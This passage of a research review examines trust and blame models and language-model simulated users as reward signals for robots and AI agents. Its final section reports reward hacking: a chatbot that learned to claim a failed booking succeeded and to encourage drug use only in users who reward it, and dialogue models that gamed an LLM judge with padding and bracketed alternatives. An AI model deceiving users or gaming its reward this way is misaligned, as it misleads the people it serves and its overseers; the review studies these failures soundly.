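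If the blame model is reliable only for ranking actions, the designer can use it to break ties. Among actions that are about equally good for the task, the robot picks the one with the least predicted blame. The designer then doesn't have to decide how many task points a unit of blame is worth. But the German employers' answers about university dropouts show that even a careful survey of the right people may get the ranking wrong.

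## Whether trust ratings predict reliance on AI

Someone answering a vignette has to guess what they would do, while an owner rating a robot they use every day only has to report how much they trust it. Even so, the owner's rating may not predict well whether they let the robot carry glasses.

### Why an honest rating may not match an act

Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, quotes Lee and See's remark that trust "guides, but does not determine, reliance". Workload also influences reliance, since a person with several tasks to do at once may hand one to a machine they doubt. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, gave 17 US Army aviators four simulated flight tasks at once, with automation available for each. When the system prompted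 them to switch the automation on, they were more likely to agree if their workload was high. Neither their trust ratings nor their general tendency to trust technology, measured by questionnaire, significantly predicted how long they left it on, though a sample of 17 is too small to rule out a modest link.

Self-confidence matters too, because the person is choosing between the machine and themselves. In Patton's experiments, people used automation more when their trust was high and their confidence in themselves was low. A clumsy owner who rates the robot 4 out of 7 might therefore let it carry the glasses, while a careful owner who rates it 6 might carry them by hand.

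The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI systems but relied on the AI systems more, because social barriers discouraged them from asking a person.

How much trust a person needs before acting on an AI's answer also depends on the stakes. One participant in *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) used AI drafts for unimportant work but checked specialised answers against academic sources. Another participant distrusted generative AI because developers had trained it on artists' work without permission, which is a good reason for a low trust rating but has little to do with whether the next answer will be correct.

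### How strong the link is

In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) measured trust and reliance in the same people. They recruited 300 participants online and analysed data from 298. Participants imagined working in a university's student support office and judged whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out, based on grades and background information. A simulated AI system advised them and was wrong about four of the 15. Participants did not learn whether each decision was right and filled in a trust questionnaire at the end.

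Reported trust had a correlation of 0.25 with how often people agreed with the AI system. About half of the participants had to decide before seeing the advice and could then change their minds. Among them, trust also had a correlation of 0.25 with how often they switched to the AI system's answer after first disagreeing with it. In each case, a straight-line prediction from trust accounts for about 6% of the variation in behavior (0.25 squared).

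People who knew little about the subject reported less trust in the AI system but relied on it about as much as everyone else.

A study of medical advice found a somewhat stronger link. Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust in AI-Generated Health Advice (TAIGHA) Scale and Short Version (TAIGHA-S)*, gave each of 385 people in the UK a description of a patient's symptoms. Participants chose between emergency care, an ordinary appointment and waiting at home, then saw a language model's advice and chose again. Afterwards they completed several questionnaires, including a new one about trust and distrust in the advice they had just read. The researchers could measure reliance only in people whose first choice differed from the advice. There were 146 of them in the journal version of July 2026, in which Kopka and colleagues give slightly lower correlations than in their December 2025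 preprint:

| What the questionnaire measures | Correlation with following the advice, preprint | Correlation, journal version | 95% interval, journal version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in this piece of advice | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.20 to 0.49 |
| Trust in the system (a widely used general survey) | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.09 to 0.39 |
| General tendency to trust technology | 0.09 | 0.07 | −0.10 to 0.23 |
| Distrust of this piece of advice | −0.19 | −0.19 | −0.34 to −0.02 |

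A correlation of 0.37 accounts for about 14% of the variation in whether people followed the advice, and 0.35 for about 12%. These shares are small, but trust ratings can still be useful for predicting what groups will do. Suppose half of all people follow the advice and trust has a bell-shaped distribution. With a correlation of 0.37, roughly 65% of the more trusting half would follow it, compared with 35% of the less trusting half. The rating is much less useful for predicting what one owner will do next.

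In both studies, participants rated their trust after they had acted. Some may have reported more trust because they had just followed the advice. If so, the correlations overstate how well a rating predicts a later decision.

Older research on automation suggests an even weaker link. Patton collected 25 correlations between people's trust ratings and their use of a machine or agreement with it. They ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, though the highest came from only six people. The average was 0.15, which means trust ratings explained about 2% of the variation in use or agreement.

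A reward based on a trust model is one step further from behaviour, because it uses predicted ratings instead of real ones. Srinivasan and Thomason's best estimator had a correlation of 0.51 with reported trust. If such an estimator were connected to reliance only through the rating, and the rating had a correlation of 0.37 with reliance, the estimator's correlation with reliance would be 0.51 × 0.37 ≈ 0.19, which would explain less than 4% of the variation in reliance. The real figure could be higher, since the robot's recent successes and failures may affect reliance directly as well as through trust. In that case, a model fitted to reliance itself would be a better choice.

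### When an agent changes people's trust

These correlations compare different people, and some people give high ratings to everything. A designer wants to know whether the same owner will rely on the robot more if its behaviour raises their trust. Experiments that change the machine are better evidence on this.

*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed such experiments and found that making automation more reliable raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised people's use of the automation. Trust and use move in the same direction, but a reward that treated a 10% rise in trust as a 10% rise in use would overstate the change in use by a factor of two.

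Drops in trust may also affect behaviour less than designers expect. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) reviewed six studies in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* and concluded that reliance does not consistently fall as much as reported trust. The evidence is thin. Only one of the six studies, by Klingbeil and colleagues, deliberately exposed people to AI errors. In that experiment, trust fell modestly, reliance fell less, and people still relied on the AI too much. In another study, describing a decision as risky affected stated trust more than actual reliance. Most of the other four did not measure a change in behaviour.

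Reliance can also change while average trust stays much the same. In the experiment by Spillner and colleagues, people who had to make an initial decision before seeing the advice accepted wrong advice significantly more often than people who saw it immediately. The order had no significant overall effect on reported trust, so a designer looking only at the ratings would have missed the extra mistakes.

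### What counts as behaviour

Some measures of reliance are themselves questionnaires. In *Measuring and Identifying Factors of Individuals' Trust in Large Language Models*, De Duro, Veltri and colleagues (2025) measured "reliance on LLMs" with statements that people agree or disagree with. One statement reads "Despite trusting LLMs' results overall, the last word is always mine". People who agreed with it tended to score higher on trust, although the second half describes someone who does not simply follow the model. The researchers suspect that some respondents reacted only to the first half. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) reports that a three-question trust scale predicted people's self-reported intention to rely on an AI system, rather than their actual reliance.

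Behavior is also an imperfect measure of trust. A person who agrees with every recommendation may trust the AI system completely, or may have reached the same answers alone. Spillner and colleagues' switch rate avoids this problem by counting only cases where the person initially disagreed with the AI. But measuring it requires people to commit to an answer before they see the advice, and in this experiment that step made them more likely to accept wrong advice.

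Economists measure trust between people with the trust game. One player sends some money to another, who decides how much to return. The amount sent measures the first player's trust, and the amount returned measures the second player's trustworthiness. The first player can lose real money by trusting. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, describe versions in which an AI system is the second player. They point out that AI systems are unlikely to value money as people do, which makes it doubtful that the game measures the same thing. A person who sends $5 to a program may just be guessing how someone programmed it to respond. Even a good measure of willingness to send money would not necessarily predict whether an owner lets a robot carry a wine glass. A designer who wants to predict that should measure interventions,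 as Chen and colleagues did.

Everett and colleagues also note that reported trust and reliance can differ in both directions. Some people say they trust an AI system but do not use it, perhaps because they are anxious about new technology. In a cross-cultural study, people reported trusting AI moral advisers less than human ones, but changed their judgements by about the same amount after advice from either.

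### What ratings are good for

It is still reasonable to measure trust. An owner who worries every time a robot picks up a plate is worse off than one who doesn't, even if both rely on it for the same chores, and only asking them would reveal the difference. A designer who cares about that worry can reasonably include trust in the reward, as long as they do not also treat it as evidence that owners use the robot well.

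Some ratings also predict behaviour better than others. Kopka and colleagues think their questionnaire did better than the general survey because it asked how people felt about following this particular advice, rather than about properties of the system. The evidence for this advantage is suggestive at best, since a standard test of the difference between 0.35 and 0.24, calculated from the published correlations, gives a p-value of about 0.09. The advantage over asking about technology in general is much clearer (p < 0.001), and it fits earlier studies cited by Srinivasan and Thomason, in which a person's general tendency to trust did not predict reliance on AI assistance. So a designer who has to use ratings should ask about the specific decision the owner is about to make. Kopka and colleagues recommend measuring behaviour alongside trust whenever possible.

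### Rewarding calibrated reliance

Even a rating that predicted reliance perfectly would not show whether the reliance was a good idea. Chen and colleagues' table-clearing task makes this easy to work out. With 3 points for moving the wine glass, −9 for breaking it and 0 if the person steps in, letting a robot try when its chance of success is *p* is worth:

3*p* − 9(1 − *p*) = 12*p* − 9

This is positive only if *p* is above 0.75. On average, letting a robot try gains 1.8 points if its success rate is 90% and loses 1.8 points if it is 60%.

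Suppose a more confident voice raises predicted trust by one point and the share of people who let the robot take the glass from 50% to 70%, but does not change how well the robot grips. The better robot's team gains 0.36 points on average, and the worse robot's team loses 0.36. But a reward for predicted trust gives both robots the same bonus. If the reward is the task score plus *w* times predicted trust, the worse robot will learn to use the confident voice whenever *w* is above 0.36. If the voice raises ratings without changing what people do, the robot still gets the bonus, even though the team's task score stays the same.

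The alternative is to reward calibrated reliance, which means that people rely on the agent when it is likely to be right and not when it is likely to be wrong. Fike and colleagues recommend aiming for calibration instead of maximum trust. But calibration is easy to define badly, because people can rely on an agent at a rate that matches its accuracy and still rely on it in the wrong cases. Patton describes "probability matching", in which people follow a machine about as often as it is right. Suppose an adviser is right 73% of the time on questions with two possible answers, and a person follows a random 73% of its recommendations and chooses the other answer for the rest. The person will be right 0.73 × 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.27 ≈ 61% of the time, compared with 73% if they followed every recommendation.

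A better reward scores each decision the person makes. An AI adviser, for example, could get one point when the person accepts correct advice or rejects wrong advice, and nothing otherwise. This requires knowing whether the advice was correct, which a model of the person's trust can't provide. The designer can train on cases with known answers or, for a physical robot, use success rates from tests on similar objects. These rates should not come from the robot's own stated confidence, because a policy could then get a higher reward by overstating it.

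The designer also needs a model of when people rely on the agent, preferably fitted to what people actually do. The reward must still include the task score, because otherwise an adviser that was always wrong and always ignored would get a perfect score for calibration.

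## Language models as stand-ins for people who trust and blame

Rewarding calibrated reliance requires a model of when people rely on the agent, and the fitted models described so far cover only the tasks their data came from. A large language model can answer questions about plates, apologies or a robot that hums while it works without being fitted first. The designer only has to describe the owner and the situation in a prompt, as dialogue benchmarks do for their simulated users.

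Language models learned from enormous amounts of text by and about people, so they have probably learned something about trust and blame. Several teams have compared the models' answers with those of real people.

### An early success

Zhang and Soh (2023), in *Large Language Models as Zero-Shot Human Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, replaced the fitted human model in the table-clearing robot's planner with a version of GPT-3.5, which read the rules and the game's history and predicted whether the person would step in. Over 10,000 simulated runs, the robot averaged 6.17 points out of 8, and the simulated person stepped in on the wine glass 35% of the time. The planner of Chen and colleagues had exactly the same figures.

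However, the simulated people in this test came from Chen and colleagues' own code and followed the fitted formula, so the result shows that the language model was a good enough substitute for the formula, not for a person. The test was also easy. All eight versions of the language-model planner scored at least 5.94, including four that used a much smaller model. With any human model that predicts more trust after a few successes, the robot will probably leave the glass until last, which is most of what it has to get right.

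Zhang and Soh tested a second plan on 65 people, who watched videos of a robot arm passing dirty utensils and could choose to fetch any utensil themselves. Participants did not know that the robot would always drop the knife, losing 10 points. Under the language-model plan, if someone let the robot pass the first two utensils, it deliberately handed over the scissors badly. Of the 20 people who saw this, 18 then fetched the knife themselves. Overall, 28% of people let this robot pass the knife, compared with 64% for a robot whose plan ignored trust. The average scores were −1.88 and −4.24, respectively (p = 0.042). Chen and colleagues had studied deliberate failure only in simulation, so this is useful evidence that it can work on people.

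The experiment did not include a robot with a fitted trust model, which might have done just as well. The language model also made a mistake a person might not have made. Five participants fetched the egg whisk themselves, and the model predicted they would not trust the robot with the knife either. The robot therefore offered them the knife, and all five accepted. They explained that its handle was like that of the spatula, which the robot had already passed.

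The wording of the prompt mattered too. When Zhang and Soh asked the smaller model to predict people's trust after a demonstration, it tended to copy the earlier ratings in the prompt until they rephrased it. Both models are long obsolete, but later models have also proved sensitive to wording.

### Simulated reliance

Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, compared language models with people more directly. Their human data come from Rel-A.I., an experiment by Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues. In the part Wang and Hu used, 50 people saw questions and only the first words of an AI agent's answers, which expressed strong, moderate or weak certainty. They chose either to use the agent's answer or to look the answer up themselves.

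The experiment covered five subjects and three levels of certainty, which gives 15 reliance rates. The level of certainty mattered much more than the subject. People relied on 83% (law) to 90% (college mathematics) of answers that began with strong certainty, and on 6% to 15% of those that began with weak certainty.

Wang and Hu gave open language models the same 90 questions. In one test, four models wrote down each time whether to rely on the agent's answer or look the answer up. The smallest always chose to look it up. Two others seldom relied on the agent even when it sounded certain, and the fourth relied on most answers even when the agent sounded unsure.

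In the other test, the models chose between options A and B, and Wang and Hu read off the probability of each. They swapped the two options and averaged the results, because the order alone changed the rates by 4 to 8 percentage points on average. These are the average errors, in percentage points:

| Source of the prediction | Reliance rates | Differences between subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 43.5 | 9.1 |
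| Qwen 32B | 35.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen 72B | 30.9 | 19.6 |
| Mistral Small | 22.5 | 8.3 |
| Assuming that the subject makes no difference | not applicable | 4.6 |
| Repeating the experiment with people (estimate) | 2.5 | 3.5 |

Every model predicted the differences between subjects less accurately than an assumption of no differences would have. Qwen 72B relied on 55% of confident answers in mathematics and 2% in law, a gap of 53 points, compared with 7 for people. In the first test, the model that always looked things up had the lowest error on this measure, 4.6, simply because its choice never varied.

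Rank correlation would have overstated how closely some of these models match people. Across the 15 rates, Qwen 72B's correlation with the human results was 0.87, but a rule that ignores the subject and uses only the average human rate for each level of certainty reaches 0.94. The model's high correlation therefore shows little more than that it relied more on confident answers. Models can also respond far less to confidence than people do. Moving from weak to strong certainty raised reliance by 77 points among people but by only 32 points for Mistral Small. A designer using that model to decide how confident a robot should sound would underestimate the effect by more than half.

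The models might still help researchers choose which comparisons to test on people, but the evidence is weak. Only eight of the 30 differences between subjects were clear in the human data, and in all eight, people relied more on answers about mathematics or algebra than on answers about a humanities subject. Qwen 7B got seven of these right, but the simple rule that people trust AI more on mathematics gets all eight. Mistral Small, which had the smallest errors, got four. Varied personas did not fix the models' errors either. In the first test, they cut one model's error on rates from 37.8 to 20.0 points but raised its error on differences from 10.3 to 17.2.

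The human data come from a small group whose individual choices are not public, so the estimate for a repeated experiment assumes that each person's decisions are independent. The language models all date from 2024 and have at most 72 billion parameters, so the audit provides little evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. It is still relevant to training, which can require millions of simulated answers, because small open models are the ones most designers could afford to use at that scale.

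### Trust in other people

*Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's answers about how people behave predict what it does when it plays a person, which would let designers check a simulator by questioning it. Three models first estimated how characteristics such as age and openness affect the amount people send in the trust game. Each model then played the sender as 50 fictional people with different characteristics.

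The models' estimates often disagreed with their play. The median rank correlation between the two was 0.83 for Gemma 2 27B, 0.50 for Llama 3.1 70B and zero for Llama 3.1 8B. These figures are rough, because some characteristics had only two or three values to rank. The models also greatly overestimated the effect of personality. Openness explained about 55 percentage points less of the variation in their play than in their estimates.

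Adding a model's own estimates to the prompt made the two Llama models more consistent and Gemma less consistent. When the researchers added slightly altered estimates instead, none of the three models followed the altered values well, with correlations of 0.30, 0.08 and −0.14. So designers who know from their own data that older owners trust robots less cannot assume that stating this in the prompt will make simulated owners behave that way.

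People also say one thing and do another, so this inconsistency does not by itself make a simulator unrealistic. Mannekote and colleagues did not compare the models with human players. Their results show that a designer has to test how a simulator behaves instead of relying on its answers about what people do.

Lerman and Dover (2025), in *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, compared how models and people trust other humans, rather than machines. Five models and 1,000 participants made decisions such as how much to lend a business owner or how long to leave children with a babysitter. The people described to them varied in competence, kindness, integrity, age, gender and religion.

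The participants and the models both generally favoured competent and honest people, but the models followed the descriptions much more closely. The correlation between competence and loan size was 0.18 for the participants and between 0.36 and 0.61 for the models. None of the three traits significantly predicted how much the participants donated to a social project, while four of the five models gave more for each trait. Part of this gap is expected, because the participants were all different people, while each model answered the same prompts repeatedly.

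That does not explain the models' stronger biases. Most of them recommended lending about $5,000 more to a man than to a woman, while demographic effects were weaker and less consistent among participants. Participants who considered someone competent also tended to consider them kind and honest, a halo effect. The models' judgements of these traits were more separate. If the same holds when robots are being judged, a real owner would be more likely than a simulated one to doubt a robot's honesty after it dropped a plate.

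### Blame for failures

Suppose two contestants work together to lift a box that takes 10 units of force. One has a strength of 8 and uses half of it, while the other has a strength of 5 and uses 80% of it. Each produces 4 units, so the box doesn't move. People tend to blame the first contestant more. That contestant made less effort and could have got the box lifted by using full strength, since 8 + 4 is more than 10. The second could not have, since 5 + 4 is only 9.

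In *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions*, Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues gave three OpenAI models 55 scenarios of this kind. The models' ratings depended mostly on how much each contestant had actually contributed, and they blamed two contestants who had produced the same force about equally. People's ratings depended on effort and on whether more or less of it could have changed the outcome.

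The models' ratings of credit were close to people's when the lift succeeded, with correlations of 0.79 to 0.90. When it failed, the correlations for blame were only −0.11 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.20 for GPT-4o and 0.46 for GPT-4. A simple formula that combined effort with how easily either contestant could have changed the outcome reached a correlation of 0.92 without any fitted coefficients. A designer who tested these language models only on successes would miss how poorly they match people's judgments of blame, and might then use them to penalise failures.

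The researchers' follow-up, *Actual or counterfactual?*, tested ten models from three companies. Larger models judged failures more like people do, but force still best explained most models' ratings. Under a penalty based on those ratings, a small robot doing all it can would get as much blame as a powerful one that was hardly trying.

Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a wider range of stories in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*. They asked 32 models 7,639 questions about who was responsible or to blame. In one story, a general orders an artillery strike without knowing that workers are in one of the target buildings, and a platoon leader who does know chooses that building. The models rated each character's responsibility and blame as none, low, medium or high.

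The best model, Grok 4.3, chose the same level as the human judges 58% of the time, and its rank correlation with them was 0.63. Most models were better at ranking characters by blame than by responsibility, but they matched the judges' exact level less often for blame. If blame is used as a penalty, the levels matter as well as the order. The human judges were two psychology experts, and Yu and colleagues kept only the questions on which the two experts agreed. This probably made the test easier, and the results don't show how well the models match ordinary people.

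Yu and colleagues also examined the internal activity of five small models, and could often tell from it whether a character had acted deliberately or had a duty to prevent the harm. When they strengthened either signal, the model tended to assign more blame, as theories of human blame predict. So even small models seem to use some of the right factors, although they often assign a different level of blame.

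In all these stories the model judges strangers, but an owner may share responsibility for what went wrong. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) studied blame among participants who had helped cause the outcome, comparing 764 people with 800 agents running on Llama 3.3 70B. Players in pairs each chose how far to go in search of food. Going further offered larger rewards but a higher risk of capture by a predator. Each pair went to the midpoint of its two choices, and each player then divided the credit or blame.

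On average, both people and agents moved towards their partner's preference. People also responded to their partner's latest move, but the agents did not detectably do so. Both groups took more credit for successes than blame for failures, although the difference was less than half as large among the agents.

The agents differed most from people in how they judged the bolder player after a failure. On a scale from 0 to 1, people took on 0.066 more blame for each step they had gone beyond their partner, while the agents took on 0.036 more. After a success, boldness affected the agents' ratings slightly more than people's. The study used only one model and assigned the agents' attitudes towards risk in their prompts.

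### Right on average, wrong about the person

Similar errors appear in many of these comparisons. The simplest is a saturated answer, one that stays at the top or bottom of the scale whatever happens. If a simulated owner always refuses to rely on the robot, every policy earns the same reward, so the reward cannot guide training.

Language models also simulate too little variation between people in some cases and too much in others. Okada and colleagues' agents varied about half as much as people in how far they went when given no instructions about risk, but more than people when given cautious, neutral and bold personas. Both errors would occur if a model relied heavily on what the prompt mentions and added little variation of its own, because simulated people would then be too alike when their descriptions matched and too different when they didn't.

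Close agreement with average human answers can hide poor predictions of individuals. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) compared models' predictions with the answers of specific people in four large collections of surveys and experiments. In one collection, the average prediction for each question correlated at 0.77 with the average human answer. But across the four collections, the predictions explained only 1.8% to 10.8% of the variation in how individuals differed from the average. In all four, predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than using the language model.

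People are somewhat inconsistent, so no model could predict these differences perfectly. In one collection, people answered the same questions twice, and about 61% of the variation in their answers was stable. Most of the stable variation came from how each person reacts to particular questions. For example, someone might trust a robot with laundry but never with glass. The language model captured about a tenth of this question-specific variation, while a person's own earlier answers captured 58%.

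Giving the model more information about each person helped only a little. With no description, the model explained 0.1% of the individual variation in one collection. Basic demographics raised this to 2.2%, and a full record of earlier survey answers raised it to 4.4%. Further training on human answers (fine-tuning) made the predictions vary almost as much as real answers, but they captured less of how individuals react to particular questions.

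If one policy has to suit all owners, a good prediction of the average may be enough. But a robot that adapts to its household needs information about how its owner differs from others, and a few ratings from that owner would probably help more than a long description in a prompt.

### Calibrating on real answers

Simulated answers can still be useful if designers combine them with real ones, using a method called prediction-powered inference. Suppose 200 owners give a new robot an average trust rating of 4.8, and a language model's predictions for the same owners average 5.5, which is 0.7 too high. If the model's predictions for 10,000 other owners from the same population average 5.6, the corrected estimate is 5.6 − 0.7 = 4.9. This correction removes the model's average error, however large it is.

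Whether the method also saves human effort depends on how well the model predicts which owners will give high ratings. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* that predictions that have a correlation of ρ with individual answers can reduce the variance of the estimate by at most ρ². With a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls by up to a quarter, so 200 owners give at most the precision that about 267 would give without the predictions. The method gives poor predictions less weight, so they do little harm.

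Wang, Hunt and colleagues applied this test to 12 behavioural experiments, using a language model given detailed profiles drawn from people's answers to a survey of more than 500 questions. The median correlation between simulated and real responses, after removing the effect of the experimental conditions, was 0.028. At that level, adding simulated responses to data from 200 people gives the same precision as data from 200.2 people. Replacing a tenth of the participants would require a correlation of about 0.32, and the highest was 0.26.

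Whether the model matched the average human result did not indicate whether its predictions would help. In an experiment on how the framing of a choice affects people, the effect was 0.76 standard deviations for people and 0.94 for the model, but the correlation between the model's individual answers and people's was 0.003. The highest correlation came from an experiment in which the model got the direction of the average effect wrong. Calibration can correct a wrong average but cannot add information about individuals that the predictions lack.

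In *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026) gave four newer models profiles of people from a 2024 European survey and asked them the survey's questions about AI. Without calibration, several models reproduced much of the order in which age and education groups ranked on general attitudes to AI, and some reproduced differences between countries. The levels were often wrong, and attitudes to specific uses of AI at work were harder to predict. The researchers argue that simulated answers should be judged on the properties a particular use requires. The right order may be enough for deciding which age groups to recruit for a robot trial, but it is not enough for a trust reward.

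Calibrating a reward is harder than calibrating a survey because training changes what the robot does. Wang, Hunt and colleagues warn that a correction measured in one population may not hold in another. It may also not hold when the robot's policy changes. A language model that overestimates trust by 0.7 points for a quiet robot might overestimate it by 2 points for one that constantly apologises. The designers would then need new ratings from real owners each time training substantially changed the robot's behaviour.

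## Training experiments in which agents exploit the simulator

Training tends to select behaviour that the human model overrates (see the first section). The experiments on this involve online shopping, chatbots and customer-service agents rather than fitted trust or blame models, but the mechanism is the same.

### How a small error grows

Suppose that, across the hundred ways of doing the chores from the first section, people's real trust has a standard deviation of half a point and the trust model's random errors have the same spread. On average, the way with the highest predicted trust will score about 1.8 points above the mean, and half of that will be error. If the designer compares 10,000 ways, the winner will score about 2.7 points above the mean, half of it again error. The random error in the winner's score therefore grows slowly, by only about half a point when the designer compares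 a hundred times as many ways.

Errors outside the range of the data can grow much faster. In this invented example, a robot has broken a plate and has ten moves left. With each move it can put away a dish, which earns 0.8 task points, or apologise. The designers had asked people to rate their blame, from 0 to 10, for a robot that said nothing after breaking a plate or apologised once. The average ratings were 6 and 5, so they fitted a straight line that stops at zero:

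predicted blame = 6 − number of apologies

The first apology lowers real blame by 1 point, the second by 0.5, the third by 0.25, and so on, so it never falls below 4. The robot's reward is its task points minus predicted blame.

| Apologies | Task points | Predicted blame | Real blame | Reward in training | Reward using real blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 6 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 7.2 | 5 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
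| 2 | 6.4 | 4 | 4.5 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 4.8 | 2 | 4.1 | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 3.2 | 0 | 4.0 | 3.2 | −0.8 |

The best policy is to apologise once. But each apology lowers predicted blame by 1 point and costs only 0.8 task points, so the trained robot apologises six times and stops only because the scale ends at zero. It gives up 4.8 task points for a six-point fall in predicted blame, of which only two points are real. (Real owners might also find the sixth apology irritating, which would make things worse.)

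The blame model predicted blame exactly in both situations in its data, so testing it on held-back ratings of the same kind could not have revealed the problem. Even if one test case in a hundred had involved six apologies, where the prediction is 4 points too low, the average error would have been 0.04 points. After training, the robot apologises six times for every broken plate, so the error is 4 points every time.

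### Virtual shoppers and simulated approval

Engineers at the Chinese shopping site Taobao met this problem before language models could simulate users. In *Virtual-Taobao*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2018) built simulated customers from about 400 million records of real searches and used them to train the site's search engine. The simulator was most accurate for search policies similar to the one that produced the records, so a powerful training method could easily find a policy that did well in simulation and poorly on the real site.

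The team could not measure how far a new policy had moved from the old one. But the search engine's actions were lists of numbers, and in the records the overall size of these lists was usually small. They therefore reduced the reward for unusually large actions:

adjusted reward = reward / (1 + excess size)

An action's excess size is how far its size exceeds 0.01, so an action of size 1.01 keeps only half its reward. In live tests, the policy trained with this limit always led to more sales than the policy trained without it. In further tests, customers bought something on 10.1% of the result pages produced by the simulator-trained policy, compared with 9.6% and 9.8% for two policies learned directly from the records.

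So a policy trained on simulated people can work on real ones. But Taobao had advantages that the designers of a household robot would lack, because its simulator learned from a very large record of what people did, and the reward was a purchase rather than a predicted attitude.

Two years later, *Interactive Search Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) objected that the search engine's actions in Virtual Taobao had no effect on what the user did next. Such a simulator could not show a policy gradually wearing out customers' patience. Simulated users have since become more common. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (Lin, Deldjoo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of recommender systems built on AI agents, found them in 13.3% of the 2024 papers it reviewed and 24.7% of the 2025 papers. The survey still lists overfitting to a simulator's quirks as an open problem.

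Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small chatbot to earn a thumbs-up from users played by other language models. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and got an error message that the user could not see. It learned to tell the user that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, users described temptations such as taking drugs. Even when only 2% of users would reward encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage those users and give everyone else sensible advice, so the harmful behavior would barely affect an average over all users.

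The attempted remedies worked only partly. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. When another language model filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to steer users away from making them.

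Williams and colleagues did not test the chatbots on people, and they call one of their four settings unrealistic. But the lie about the booking is probably not a simulator artefact, because a real traveller could not see the error message either and might well give a thumbs-up before learning the truth at the airport. It looks more like the manipulation described in the first section, where the simulated person is accurate enough and the problem is the reward.

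Two later projects, *RLVER* and *EIBench* (described in the first section), still take the reward from the simulated user. Others take it from a check on the finished task, so pleasing the user does not by itself increase the reward.

### Overfitting to a predictable user

Checking the finished task does not stop agents from exploiting the simulator, because the simulated user still supplies half of the conversation. In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained customer-service agents whose reward depended on whether they left a database, such as a shop's list of orders, in the right state. In one experiment, the researchers trained the same 32-billion-parameter model twice with DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the user, and changed only the simulated user's temperature, which sets how randomly a language model chooses its words. The user's replies were highly predictable at 0.1 and more varied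 at 1.0.

The agent with the predictable user learned faster and earned higher rewards. Zeng and colleagues then tested both agents with GPT-4.1 as the user. On retail tasks, the score of the agent trained at 0.1 peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply, though they plot the fall without giving its size. The score of the agent trained at 1.0 held steady or improved, and eventually overtook that of the agent trained at 0.1. When DeepSeek-V3.2 played the user in testing, as it had in training, the decline disappeared.

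The agent trained at 0.1 had therefore overfitted to its user. The team suggests that such agents learn phrasings that draw extra hints or favourable replies from a particular language model, but gives no examples. GPT-4.1 is also only a simulated user, so the experiment does not show how either agent would do with real customers.

Overfitting may also have inflated the project's main result, an agent that completed 79.5% of benchmark tasks, compared with 40.7% for the original model. That agent trained at the safer temperature of 1.0, but DeepSeek-V3.2 played the user in both training and testing. In the other experiment, testing with the same simulated user as in training had failed to reveal the overfitting.

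### A judge that passed its checks

In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a small language model to write the next line of an everyday conversation. Another copy of the same model acted as judge, giving each attempt up to one point for matching the meaning of what the person had written and up to one for including the same information. They also tested their trained models on people.

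On both criteria, the scores of a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, correlated above 0.5 with human ratings, and the small judge's scores correlated above 0.5 with those of Opus 4.5. The team dropped two other criteria, intention and style, because even Opus 4.5 agreed poorly with people on them.

In training, the judge's score rose to about 1.4 out of 2, or 1.8 for a version that reasoned before replying. Two people then compared 100 replies from each model with the real ones, without knowing which were real. The untrained model had a win rate of 36.5%, while neither model trained with the judge won any comparisons. The trained models were also worse at predicting the real replies, whose average log-probability fell from −3.56 to −4.4 without reasoning and −10.2 with it.

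The trained models wrote very long replies, kept reaffirming details of the conversation, asked needless questions and repeated the previous line word for word. Some put several alternative replies in brackets, presumably because one of them might match. The researchers blocked some of the simpler tricks with filters and tried a reward based on length, but other tricks appeared.

All of these tricks worked less well on Opus 4.5, though Gandhi and colleagues give no figures. A stronger judge is probably harder to fool, but this comparison makes it look safer than it is, because the models were trained against the small judge and none were trained against Opus 4.5.

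Training directly on the human replies, without a judge, worked much better. It raised the win rate to 47.25%, and to 49.75% for a version that also learned to reason. A win rate of 50% would mean that people liked the model's replies as much as the human ones. Designers with enough human data to check a judge may sometimes do better by training on that data instead.

### Calibrating the simulated user

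An obvious next step is to make the simulated user more realistic before training the agent. In *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had a large language model, Qwen3-235B, play a user and fine-tuned a smaller model to imitate it. They then froze this calibrated simulator and trained an agent against it. They describe their method as aligning a simulator with real human behaviour, but Qwen3-235B produced the "human" side of the calibration data.

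The agent helped users edit documents and solve maths problems. The score and the reward for editing were both BLEU, which measures how closely the final text matches the wording of a reference text.

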